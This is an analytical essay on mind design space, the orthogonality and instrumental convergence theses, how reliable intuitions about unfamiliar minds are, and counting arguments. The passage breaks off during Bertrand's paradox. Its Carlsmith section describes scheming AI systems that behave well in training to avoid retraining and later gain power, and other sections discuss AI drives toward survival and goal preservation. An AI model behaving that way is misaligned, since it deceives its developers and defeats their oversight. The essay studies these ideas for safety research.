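# Intuitions about what most possible minds would do: how reliable they are and how they can be tested

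## Possible minds and the claims made about them

Mind design space is the set of all possible minds. Writers on the subject picture similar designs as lying close together in it. It includes every human and animal mind, any minds that have evolved on other planets, the artificial minds that engineers have built or could build, and a great many minds that will never exist. The idea comes up in arguments about what an unfamiliar mind would be like. These arguments are usually about a mind's default disposition, meaning what it would tend to want or do if nobody took special care to make it otherwise. Some people are confident that most minds would care nothing for human beings, while others are just as confident that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become kind. Neither side has much of a sample to draw on, since the only minds anyone has examined are those of animals on Earth and machines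 built by humans.

Testing an intuition about what possible minds would do requires knowing which set of minds it is about, and whether it is meant to apply to all, most or only some of them. People who state such intuitions often don't specify either.

### The map

The philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, reports that Sloman wanted to compare "behaving systems" with one another instead of dividing the universe into minds and non-minds. Sloman listed differences such as whether a system processes serially or in parallel, whether its design is fixed or reprogrammable, and whether it can model other systems or postpone a goal. He also thought that the space had many discontinuities, though later authors sometimes draw it as smooth. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible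 Minds*, includes in the space the kinds of intelligence that could have evolved but never did.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, pictures possible minds as regions of a larger space. In a 2008 book chapter that Yampolskiy quotes, the space is a huge map on which a tiny circle holds all humans, a slightly larger one holds all biological life, and the rest is minds in general. Yudkowsky's essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes a sphere in which humanity is a tiny dot. Around the dot are minds that might be much smarter than humans but that humans would still recognise as people, then everything that such people might grow into, then the rest of the sphere. He argues that humans form a natural class because they share one brain architecture, but that AIs do not form such a class, and two AI designs might resemble each other less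 than a person resembles a petunia.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) makes the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* by comparing Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their brains would look nearly identical side by side. The two seem vastly different only because people judge personality on a scale fitted to other human beings.

Yampolskiy tries to make the space of possible minds exact by treating every mind as a program, every program as a string of binary digits, and every such string as a whole number, so that all minds could in principle be listed. The list is infinite, because a mind whose favourite number is N can always be copied and its favourite number changed to N + 1. Human minds are then a finite subset of an infinite set. Yampolskiy closes by expecting a new science of minds to bring out the "inhumanity of most possible minds". But "most" has no definite meaning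 in an infinite set without a probability distribution, and he lists the distribution of minds over the space among the things this science has yet to study.

A prior probability is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the relevant evidence. A measure is a rule that assigns a probability to each region of a space of possibilities. Suppose the minds on Yampolskiy's list differ only in their favourite number, and the mind with favourite number 1 gets probability 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on, for a total of 1. The nine minds with single-digit favourites then hold 511/512 of the probability, although there are infinitely many others. If the probability is instead shared equally among the first billion minds, the same nine hold nine billionths of it. It can't be shared equally over the whole list, because infinitely many equal positive shares would add up to more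 than 1. Equal shares cause paradoxes in other spaces too. The small size of the dot on Yudkowsky's map doesn't show that the minds inside it are improbable, because area on a drawing is not a measure and the map gives no reason to prefer one measure to another.

### Which minds "most minds" refers to

"Most minds" can mean most of all possible minds, most of the minds that a given process would produce, or most of the minds that people will build. The process could be natural selection or a particular way of training a machine. Running it many times under varied conditions would produce a population with its own proportions of different kinds of minds. What people build also depends on what they want, what they can afford and what the law allows.

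The claim that most chess programs try to win is true or false depending on which programs are counted. It is false for the set of all possible players, which includes every way of assigning a legal move to every position, because nearly all of them are aimless. For players produced by a training process that rewards programs according to the result of each game, it depends on the reward, since a process that rewarded losing would produce players that try to lose. Among the chess programs that people have built, nearly all try to win, because that is what programmers and buyers want.

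Applying a claim about one population to a different one is an old mistake. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* describes a creationist argument that, because only a tiny fraction of a protein's possible amino acid sequences work, nobody could find a working one at random. The premise is about all possible sequences, but natural selection keeps sequences that work and varies them slightly, rather than drawing from the whole set at random.

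Current AI systems are produced by training neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out more or less random. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and scores the errors. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats the cycle many times. This method is called gradient descent. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of human writing. They usually then train it further with reward. People or other programs score its answers, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the reward, but they do not write the finished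 network's goals into it line by line. What a trained network will do by default therefore depends on which parameter settings this procedure tends to reach.

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent, one far beyond human ability, would want. Two of them depend on knowing where the agent came from. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third way is to identify means that are useful for many different goals, which is meant to work without knowing the agent's origin.

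### All, most and at least one

Claims about minds also differ in strength. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, illustrates why this matters by supposing that designing a mind involves a billion separate yes-or-no choices. Thirty such choices give more than a billion designs, and a billion choices give 2 to the power of one billion, a number about 300 million digits long. A claim that every design has some property has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one design has it has that many chances to be true.

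Claims about most designs are different, because the sheer number of designs does not settle them. Only about one design in a million has "yes" for each of the first twenty choices, yet those designs are far too numerous to list. Nearly every design has "yes" for between 49 and 51 per cent of all the choices, for the same reason that a long run of coin tosses comes out close to half heads, but there are exceptions, such as the design with "yes" throughout. To support a claim about most designs, someone has to work out what share of them has the property and defend treating each design as equally probable. According to Arbital, most designs may well share some properties, but where a common property is unwelcome, engineers may be able to find an unusual design without it.

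The talk of "chances" is imprecise, because no number of extra designs can produce a contradictory property. Arbital's companion page, *Orthogonality Thesis*, includes a sceptic's objection that, by the same reasoning, some possible minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5, and that such minds might be feeble, needlessly complicated or unlikely ever to occur. Arbital concedes that, for a reader who is not already persuaded, the size of the space of possible minds supports at best an "ultraweak" claim about goals.

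Yudkowsky himself advises readers to "resist the temptation to generalize over all of mind design space". If we consider only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he argues, any universal generalisation has 2 to the power of a trillion chances to fail. He applies this equally to claims that all minds do something and claims that no minds do. He thinks people feel they know what a generic mind would do because they imagine what they would do in its place. He recommends reasoning from the make-up of a particular mind to its behaviour instead. This advice counts against fearful generalisations as much as hopeful ones, and the essay contains no argument about what most minds would want.

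### The orthogonality thesis

Much of the dispute about AI draws on two theses that Bostrom stated in 2012. One is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom calls intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a brilliant agent could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few weak constraints. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

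Bostrom draws partly on David Hume, who held that beliefs move nobody to act without some desire, but his argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. Müller and Cannon objected in 2021 that the standard argument from these ideas to existential risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) examines the ambiguity and concludes that the argument holds despite it.

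Bostrom explains in a footnote that his orthogonality thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a similarly restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents "can exist" with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. Neither thesis implies anything about how likely each goal is, so both could be true whether 99 in every 100 AI systems turned out kind or only one did.

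Arbital also describes a strong form of the thesis. If aliens paid people well for paperclips, people could work out how to make them without special difficulty. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same problem, so it need not be twisted or inefficient. If this is right, there is one less reason to expect such agents to be rare, but how often any training process would produce one remains an open question.

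Some readers mistake claims about what is possible for claims about what is probable. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes between the claims that unfriendly AI is possible, that it has a substantial chance of happening, and that intelligence and motivation are statistically independent. In one poll reported in the post, 14 of 16 people took the orthogonality thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In another, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, and some respondents may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication". Other examples are easy to find, though. In a discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive*, a contributor states the thesis as a claim about possible systems, but adds in a footnote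 that people who expect disaster really mean something stronger, that a generic AI made by humans will not have recognisably human values.

Bostrom writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a claim about what processes tend to produce, not just about what is possible, so it needs separate evidence. He made it before developers began to train large networks on human writing.

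### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he names are survival, keeping one's present final goals intact, better thinking, better technology, and resources. For example, an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can do more to bring it about if the agent is still around later, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own existence. Stephen Omohundro had earlier described similar "basic drives". These are default dispositions in the sense used here, because he expected advanced AI systems to have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

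The words "likely" and "many" make Bostrom's version a claim about probability, and he hedges it more than people who repeat it tend to. He notes that an agent might change its own goals to win a partner's trust, or drop part of a goal that takes too much space to store. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence. The case for unlimited acquisition of resources is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, since among competitors of similar power a latecomer may find nothing left to take. Even where the reasons apply, they predict only that the agent will pursue such means, not which steps it will take. A claim about a wide range of goals is also weaker than a claim about most goals, which later researchers have tried to establish with proofs about agents whose goals are random. Even a result about most goals might not hold for the goals of systems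 that people build.

### The competing intuitions

One common intuition is that most minds would be indifferent to humans. Arbital's example is a paperclip maximiser that takes a person apart for their atoms. It computes only how many paperclips will result, so it does not disagree with anyone about the value of human life. A second intuition, that most minds would seek power, is compatible with the first and rests on instrumental convergence. Bostrom combines the two when he warns that an agent whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi could have reason to remove people who might threaten its work.

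The opposing hope is that intelligent minds converge on morality or kindness. In what Arbital calls the inevitabilist version, an AI built to make paperclips would reflect on its goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. According to Arbital, nobody known to be well versed in the arguments thinks that capable systems adopt human-friendly goals automatically. Milder versions are harder to dismiss. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that a system might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. It also suggests that developers, who overwhelmingly want AI with motives compatible with human life, might find such motives not much harder to produce than others. This second suggestion could be true even if most possible minds were monstrous. Convergence could also be bad for humans. Arbital reports, with some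 doubt about the wording, that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems, and that human-friendly ones may not be among them.

The last intuition is that smarter minds are more coherent, meaning that they act more as if they had one consistent set of goals. An old argument for this is that if an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Bostrom doubts that this gives agents a general reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by being incoherent and saves the effort of fixing it. On that view, how coherent a smarter mind becomes would depend a good deal on how often inconsistency harms it in its environment.

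## How well people judge unfamiliar cases and unfamiliar minds

Many people who have a view about what most minds would want hold it because it seemed obvious when they considered the question, not because they reached it by argument. Psychologists and philosophers have studied such intuitive judgements for decades, usually with no interest in alien or artificial minds, and their work gives some idea of when these judgements deserve trust.

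### When expert intuition works

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain why some professionals have excellent intuitions and others have poor ones. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition. Something in the situation brings back a pattern stored in the expert's memory, and the pattern provides the answer.

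On this view, the environment must be regular enough to contain cues that go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with them, including several cues that were not in the medical literature.

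When either condition is missing, people can gain confidence from experience without gaining skill. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but his feeling of knowing remained just as strong. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid and checked it by feeling the patient's tongue. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease on his unwashed hands. According to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*, researchers have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but develops only under conditions they can specify.

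Judgements about minds that nobody has met fail the second condition, because nobody has guessed what a mind from another planet would want and then found out the answer, often enough to improve. It is less clear whether they fail the first. There may be strong regularities connecting how a mind comes about with what it ends up wanting, but nobody could have learned them from minds that nobody has observed. Kahneman and Klein write that a valid intuition without any opportunity to learn could come only from luck or magic.

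Skill in a neighbouring field doesn't make up for a lack of feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who are good at some of their tasks and poor at others as having "fractionated expertise", and they think this is normal. Auditors who judge accounts receivable well may be much worse at detecting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. An engineer who trains neural networks soon learns whether her guess about a training run was correct, so she may have real skill at making such guesses. She has had no such feedback on her intuitions about what a vastly more capable system would want. Scored forecasts could supply some of it, but only for systems that people later build.

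Answers come to mind even when people lack the relevant skill, and anchoring is one reason those answers can be wrong. If an experimenter first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs. If the figure is $30,000, they are more likely to think of Volkswagens. Their estimates of the average price can differ by as much as half the gap between the two figures. People judging what most minds are like also have to rely on the examples that occur to them, many of which probably come from films, novels and a few famous thought experiments.

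Another cause is that people answer an easier question in place of the one they face. When people are told that a student called Julie read fluently at the age of four, most guess a university grade average about as impressive as her early reading, although the two are only weakly related. For possible minds, the easier question might be how vividly one can picture a cold machine or a wise one, but this is a conjecture, since the experiments were about cars and grades. Kahneman and Klein also report that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, whatever its quality. If so, a consistent story about a superintelligence will tend to convince people whether or not any real system would behave that way.

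### Can anyone calibrate an intuition?

Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on Reflective Equilibrium*, compared philosophers' use of intuitions with scientists' use of observations. Scientists can test their instruments. When Galileo reported mountains on the Moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. According to Cummins, the proper response was to point the telescope at something of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced.

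Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, explains why Cummins thinks nobody can calibrate philosophical intuitions, that is, check how accurate they are. A test would need some access to the facts that didn't depend on intuition. Experts' intuitions can't provide this because they need testing too, and testing only cases on which everyone already agrees would be pointless. A fully worked-out theory of the subject might provide it, but anyone who had one could use it to answer the question. Cummins concludes that intuition is useless, since "it can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

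The usual reply to Cummins's demand is that it would undermine every basic source of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if each source needs certifying by an independent one, then that one needs certifying too, and so on without end. Irikefe gives the example of an eye test. The ophthalmologist relies on her own eyesight to run it. A colleague may have tested hers, but eventually there must be a pair of eyes that nobody has tested. Relying on hearing or smell instead only moves the problem to another sense. So either nobody is justified in believing anything, or some sources can justify beliefs without independent certification, and intuition might be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that anyone who argues for Cummins's demand will probably have to rely on intuitions about what justifies a belief.

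This is a good reply to a demand that covers every source of evidence, but it does little to support intuitions about default dispositions. Perception and memory are basic because people can't check them without using them. But what a kind of mind does by default is an ordinary fact about behaviour, so anyone can check a guess about it once a mind of that kind exists. A critic of such guesses also doesn't need Cummins's strong principle. Even philosophers who reject it typically accept that good reason to think a source unreliable cancels any support it would otherwise give, and the lack of any chance to learn is such a reason.

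In 2012, Jonathan Weinberg and several colleagues proposed a more modest test, extrapolative calibration, which checks a source where checking is possible and then extends the result to cases where it isn't. They doubted that philosophers yet had a fruitful way to do this, whereas Irikefe argues that philosophical intuitions can already pass the test. The telescope again illustrates the difficulty. Edouard Machery, whom Irikefe quotes, points out that Galileo tested his instrument on towers and other objects on Earth, never on lunar craters. This gave opponents such as Martin Horky room to object, because the heavens might have differed from the Earth in some way that mattered. Galileo was right about the Moon's mountains, but his inference from towers to the Moon depended on light behaving alike in both places. Someone who has tested her intuitions about minds on dogs, crows and language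 models would need comparable grounds for extending them to very different minds.

### Remote possibilities

In "Modal Epistemology" (1998), the philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued that people know much less than they think about what is possible. According to the *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021), he accepts that we know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood two feet to the left of where it is, but denies that we have such knowledge about matters remote from ordinary experience. He compares this to judging distance by eye. People judge the distance of nearby objects well, but before the rise of science they trusted the same ability for the Moon and stars and were badly wrong.

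Van Inwagen's best-known example is transparent iron. Picturing a scientist who accepts a Nobel Prize and holds up what looks like a piece of glass is not enough to imagine it, because the same picture would fit a hoax. He thinks that imagining transparent iron would require the level of structural detail that physicists use to explain superconductivity. He suspects that philosophers miss this because they wrongly infer that something is possible when they find no contradiction in it. In the same way, it would be a mistake to conclude that people could live on every island that a map doesn't mark as uninhabitable, since the map may not mark all the uninhabitable ones.

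The same doubt applies to minds. Bostrom writes that one can "easily conceive" of an artificial intelligence whose only basic goal is to count grains of sand. A follower of van Inwagen would ask how much of that mind one has really conceived. A picture of a machine that talks brilliantly and cares only about sand leaves out how the machine reasons, what form its goal takes inside it and what keeps the goal fixed while it learns. The hopeful picture, in which a superintelligence reads all of moral philosophy and becomes gentle, has the same gaps. The sceptic cannot declare either mind impossible, because the doubt also covers judgements of impossibility. Bostrom also gives an argument for the orthogonality thesis, which readers can assess without trusting their imaginations.

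In *Moderate Modal Skepticism*, Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri dispute the theory behind van Inwagen's argument. He assumes that to learn that something is possible, a person has to imagine a whole possible world that contains it, in enough detail to exclude the alternatives. They reply that it is far from obvious that such complete worlds exist, or that knowledge of possibility would have to depend on them. They turn instead to a method described by Timothy Williamson, in which a person supposes that the thing exists, uses everything else they know to work out what would follow, and accepts that it is possible if a proper search finds no contradiction.

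Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri also consider a quick argument for scepticism that would appeal to many people who distrust intuitions about alien minds. According to this argument, natural selection rewarded accurate judgement only about situations close to those our ancestors faced, so we have no reason to trust our judgement beyond them. They respond that the same reasoning would count against arithmetic with large prime numbers, which people rightly trust. This is a strong response to the general argument, but arithmetic has proofs, and different people can check the same calculation in different ways, while a bare feeling about alien minds has neither advantage. Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri themselves conclude that a weaker version of van Inwagen's thesis survives and supports the lesson about method that he wanted to draw.

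Others resist even that much doubt. *Modal epistemology made concrete* defends the practice of inferring possibility from conceivability, and notes that scepticism about it threatens a well-established way of doing philosophy. Even if the defence succeeds, it supports only claims about what is possible.

### Strange cases

Experiments led Machery to a similar doubt. Researchers in experimental philosophy present thought experiments to members of the public and record their verdicts. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Machery argued from two decades of such studies that these verdicts are unreliable because they vary too much with who is answering and how the experimenter presents the case. He blamed features of the cases themselves. According to Cappelen's *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, the main ones are that the cases are unusual, that they separate properties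 which normally occur together, and that readers struggle to tell the details of the story from the point at issue. LSE's review of Machery's book explains that philosophers can't easily avoid these features because rival theories tend to agree about everyday situations, so only a strange case will distinguish them.

A superintelligent paperclip maker has all of these features. Nobody has met one, and it combines enormous intelligence with a single trivial aim, while every highly intelligent creature people know has many concerns. Readers may also find it hard to tell how much of their reaction comes from the absurdity of paperclips.

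Cappelen replies that strangeness alone doesn't make a case hard to judge. There are no orange elephants, yet anyone can judge that an orange elephant could run or fall ill. If a room holds two pink elephants, one orange and one grey, and seven more orange ones walk in, anyone can work out that it now holds eight orange elephants. Machery answers that the colour isn't "germane" to getting such judgements right. Cappelen objects that colour is plainly germane to questions about orange elephants, and that Machery never says what makes a feature germane. He also notes that Machery confidently classifies philosophers' cases as unusual, which would be odd if people couldn't judge unusual cases reliably. In *X-Phi within its proper bounds*, Dixon (2024) also rejects Machery's argument.

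Cappelen's reply works because the number of elephants follows from the description of the room. Some judgements about possible minds also follow from a description. For example, an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to survive, however odd the agent is, and the instrumental convergence thesis depends on this step. But the proportion of trained systems that would acquire such a goal doesn't follow from a description, so the reader has to guess. The reply therefore defends parts of the case for convergent means better than it defends any opinion about how common various goals are.

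### Seeing minds in things

A further problem with judging unfamiliar minds is that people very readily attribute human thoughts and motives. The classic demonstration is Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. One described it in mostly geometric terms, two described birds, and the rest described people who fought, chased one another and hid. Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as persons and asked what each was like, and most saw the large triangle as aggressive.

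The experiment shows how easily people come up with a story about motives when they see things move in certain ways. It does not show that the students held a false belief, because they knew they were watching shapes. The experiment also shows that agreement between observers is weak evidence about a mind. The students broadly agreed about the temper of a triangle that had none, either because they shared habits of interpretation or because the film-makers had arranged the movements to suggest that temper.

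In *On Seeing Human* (2007), a theoretical paper that drew on earlier research, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors that affect when people see humanlike minds in nonhuman things. The first is the knowledge that comes to mind. People know more about human minds than about any other kind, so they start from that knowledge and adjust only if they have better information. The second is the wish to understand and predict things, which a human-style explanation can seem to satisfy. The third is the wish for company. The theory predicts that people will see more of a mind in things that behave unpredictably, and that lonely people will see minds in things more than others do.

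Experiments by the same researchers and their colleagues supported both predictions. In one, published in 2008, they gave people fake personality test results. Those told they would probably end up alone then reported stronger belief in supernatural agents, such as ghosts and God, than those told they would have lasting relationships. In a 2010 series, people attributed more of a mind to gadgets described as unpredictable. These studies relied heavily on questionnaires, and someone who says a gadget has a mind of its own may not mean it literally. They also measured how much mind people attributed to things, rather than how well people predicted what an actual mind would do. Still, the first factor should matter a great deal for minds nobody has met, because people have nothing better to correct their starting point with.

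Bostrom quotes a clear example from Yudkowsky of mistaking a human response for one that any mind would share. Covers of old pulp science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, but an insect-like alien with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find a woman attractive. Yudkowsky thinks the artist never considered the monster's mind, and treated the woman's attractiveness as a property like her height, to which any observer would respond. This is guesswork about the artist, since magazine covers had to appeal to human buyers. The mistake is still a real one, and a person who expects every intelligent mind to see the value of kindness may be making it too.

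Bostrom thinks some things about an alien would be predictable. An evolved creature might well have motives related to food, injury, disease or protecting its young, and one from a social species might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not have any of these motives. He also points out that anthropomorphism distorts judgements of ability in more than one direction. People may credit a simple chatbot, such as the 1960s program ELIZA, with real understanding. They may also underestimate how hard it is to build a machine that can see or walk, because people do both easily.

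### What animal psychologists learned

People who study animals ran into these problems long before chatbots existed. In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read and tell the time, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was sincere, and a commission that examined the horse in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the person questioning Hans knew the answer. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew it and nearly always wrong when the questioner didn't. He also failed when he could not see the questioner.

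Pfungst then found the signal. Questioners unknowingly leaned forward very slightly when the tapping was due to begin, and raised their heads very slightly when Hans reached the correct number. To check this, Pfungst took the horse's part. He asked visitors to his laboratory to think of a number, tapped with his hand while he watched them, and found that most gave him the same signals.

Hans was remarkably good at reading people. Enthusiasts mistook this for arithmetic, and those who suspected fraud were also wrong. Watching more ordinary performances would not have shown whether Hans was calculating or following the questioner's movements, because every one fitted both explanations. Pfungst settled the question by finding a situation in which the horse would behave differently depending on which explanation was true.

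The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule for such cases in 1894. Under Morgan's canon, researchers should not explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one would account for it. He had in mind animals like his dog Tony, who let himself out of the garden by lifting the gate latch with his head. Morgan had watched Tony poke his head through the railings in one place after another until he happened to raise the latch, and then take weeks to do it without fumbling. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches. Morgan later added that the canon allows the higher explanation for a species that has shown the ability elsewhere.

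The canon helps researchers avoid crediting animals with humanlike traits they lack, but it can also lead them to miss traits that animals have, because the lower explanation may be false. In the 1990s, the primatologist Frans de Waal named this second mistake anthropodenial, the refusal in advance to see humanlike traits in animals. Chimpanzees often kiss and embrace after a fight, and de Waal thought it reasonable to call this reconciliation. His main argument was that if two closely related species behave alike in similar circumstances, the simplest hypothesis is that they inherited the same psychology from a common ancestor. A researcher who posits two unrelated mechanisms has more to explain. The argument is strong for chimpanzees but weakens with evolutionary distance from humans, and it gives no support for likenesses between humans and a mind that shares no ancestor with them.

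In 2013 the philosopher Cameron Buckner identified another source of error, which he calls anthropofabulation: researchers often measure animals against an idealised picture of what people do. For example, sceptics have argued that a chimpanzee that takes account of what a rival can see may only be following learned rules about where the rival's eyes are pointing. They may be right, but people often rely on such cues too, and few human acts would pass a test that excluded them. Buckner later made the same complaint about comparisons between people and neural networks. A critic may conclude that a network lacks real goals because its aims shift with the situation, without asking how steady human aims are.

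### Which intuitions should be weakest

This evidence suggests that the least trustworthy of the rival intuitions is that any sufficiently intelligent mind would become kind, at least when people hold it only because it seems right. The intuition covers every intelligent mind, however remote, but people have experience of intelligence like their own in only one species. They also probably reach it by imagining themselves with greater intelligence, which is the habit that Epley and his colleagues describe. Arguments from the causes of human kindness are different because evidence about those causes can support or undermine them.

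Someone who fears that a superintelligence will resent its makers or enjoy domination is projecting human motives just as much as someone who expects it to be gentle. The intuition that most minds would seek power is better supported when it follows from the description of an agent and its task. Picturing an ambitious machine adds no further support. Researchers can at least study people, animals and existing machines to see whether smarter minds are more coherent, so mistaken intuitions about that might be corrected.

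People who expect indifference have usually taken care not to project, which gives their view an advantage over simple hopefulness, but this care doesn't teach them how common indifference is. They also run the risk de Waal described, that someone who has learned to distrust every sign of likeness will overlook a real one. Language models are a hard case. They share no ancestor with people, so de Waal's argument from descent doesn't apply to them, but learning from human writing could still give them some human dispositions. It could equally teach them to produce the signs of those dispositions without having them. Reading more of their conversation may not show which has happened, just as watching Hans answer more sums would not have shown how he did it.

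## Counting arguments and the principle of indifference

Many people who expect AI systems to have alien goals argue that far more possible minds have such goals than lack them, so a mind will probably have them. This is a counting argument, an inference from "more possible minds have property X than lack it" to "a mind will probably have X". It needs a premise that connects numbers with probabilities, usually the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Someone who gives each card in a shuffled pack a 1 in 52 chance of being on top is using this rule.

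### Carlsmith's two arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether ordinary training methods might produce schemers, which are AI systems that perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. For example, a system that wanted to build as many solar panels as possible might give helpful answers only so that its developers don't retrain it. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a system that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has been pretrained and then trained with human feedback on long real-world tasks.

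A good part of that estimate comes from counting. Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is one round of a training task. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument then runs as follows:

1. A system that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It could want the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
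2. A schemer can earn high reward with a very wide range of goals that reach beyond the episode, because it collects the coins as a means to its goal.
3. So there are more possible schemers that earn high reward than possible non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The claim about schemers holds only if scheming is a good strategy. If retraining would change a system's goals no matter how well it behaved, most of the goals on the list would give the system no reason to scheme.

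The strict argument is better than the simpler one that most goals are bad and so an AI system will probably have a bad goal. The simpler argument leaves out how developers select a system. Most arrangements of car parts are not a car, but factories still build cars, an example Carlsmith credits to Ben Garfinkel. The strict argument allows for some selection, since it compares only systems that earn high reward.

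Even so, Carlsmith doesn't accept the last step. It would follow if training were equally likely to produce each high-reward system, but schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might make training more likely to produce one than the other. He compares this to guessing where Bob went for dinner. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob may prefer Mexican food. Someone who doesn't know Bob's tastes might reasonably spread probability over cuisines instead of individual restaurants.

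Training might also overcome a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. Carlsmith imagines a ratio of 2^100 to 1. If each step of gradient descent at least halves the number of goals still in contention, 100 steps are enough to overcome that ratio, and he understands that a large training run may involve more than a million. But the ratio is invented, and gradient descent can only narrow down the goals through differences in performance, while a successful schemer performs well by definition. Carlsmith hopes that scheming has disadvantages, such as the extra thought it requires, that would lead training to favor a system that doesn't scheme.

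Carlsmith is persuaded by a looser argument, which he calls the hazy counting argument. If scheming is a good strategy, there seem to be many ways a system could become a schemer and still earn high reward. So without some further account of why training would avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals that could lead to scheming still matters, because it makes scheming more plausible than an outcome that depends on one peculiar goal. For example, a system might behave well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, but Carlsmith sees no need to give that possibility much weight.

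He admits that the hazy argument is informal and unprincipled, and in a footnote he wonders whether he finds it persuasive only because he has spent so much time among people who take scheming seriously. This is a real possibility, for the same reason that Kahneman's anchors work. An outcome that people discuss constantly comes to mind easily, and it is hard to tell by introspection whether it seems probable for any better reason.

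Nonetheless, Carlsmith thinks the burden of proof is on those who expect a good result. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he asks on what grounds anyone would assume that training has produced a non-schemer if they accept that a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming and that schemers would do nearly as well as possible in training. The question is fair, but someone who can't answer it learns only that they lack grounds for confidence, and still doesn't know how probable a schemer is.

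### How the answer depends on the description

The principle of indifference has a well-known defect, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand illustrated in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and asked how likely a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

One method is to pick both ends of the chord at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end of the chord. The chord is then longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners. That arc is a third of the circumference, so the probability is 1/3.

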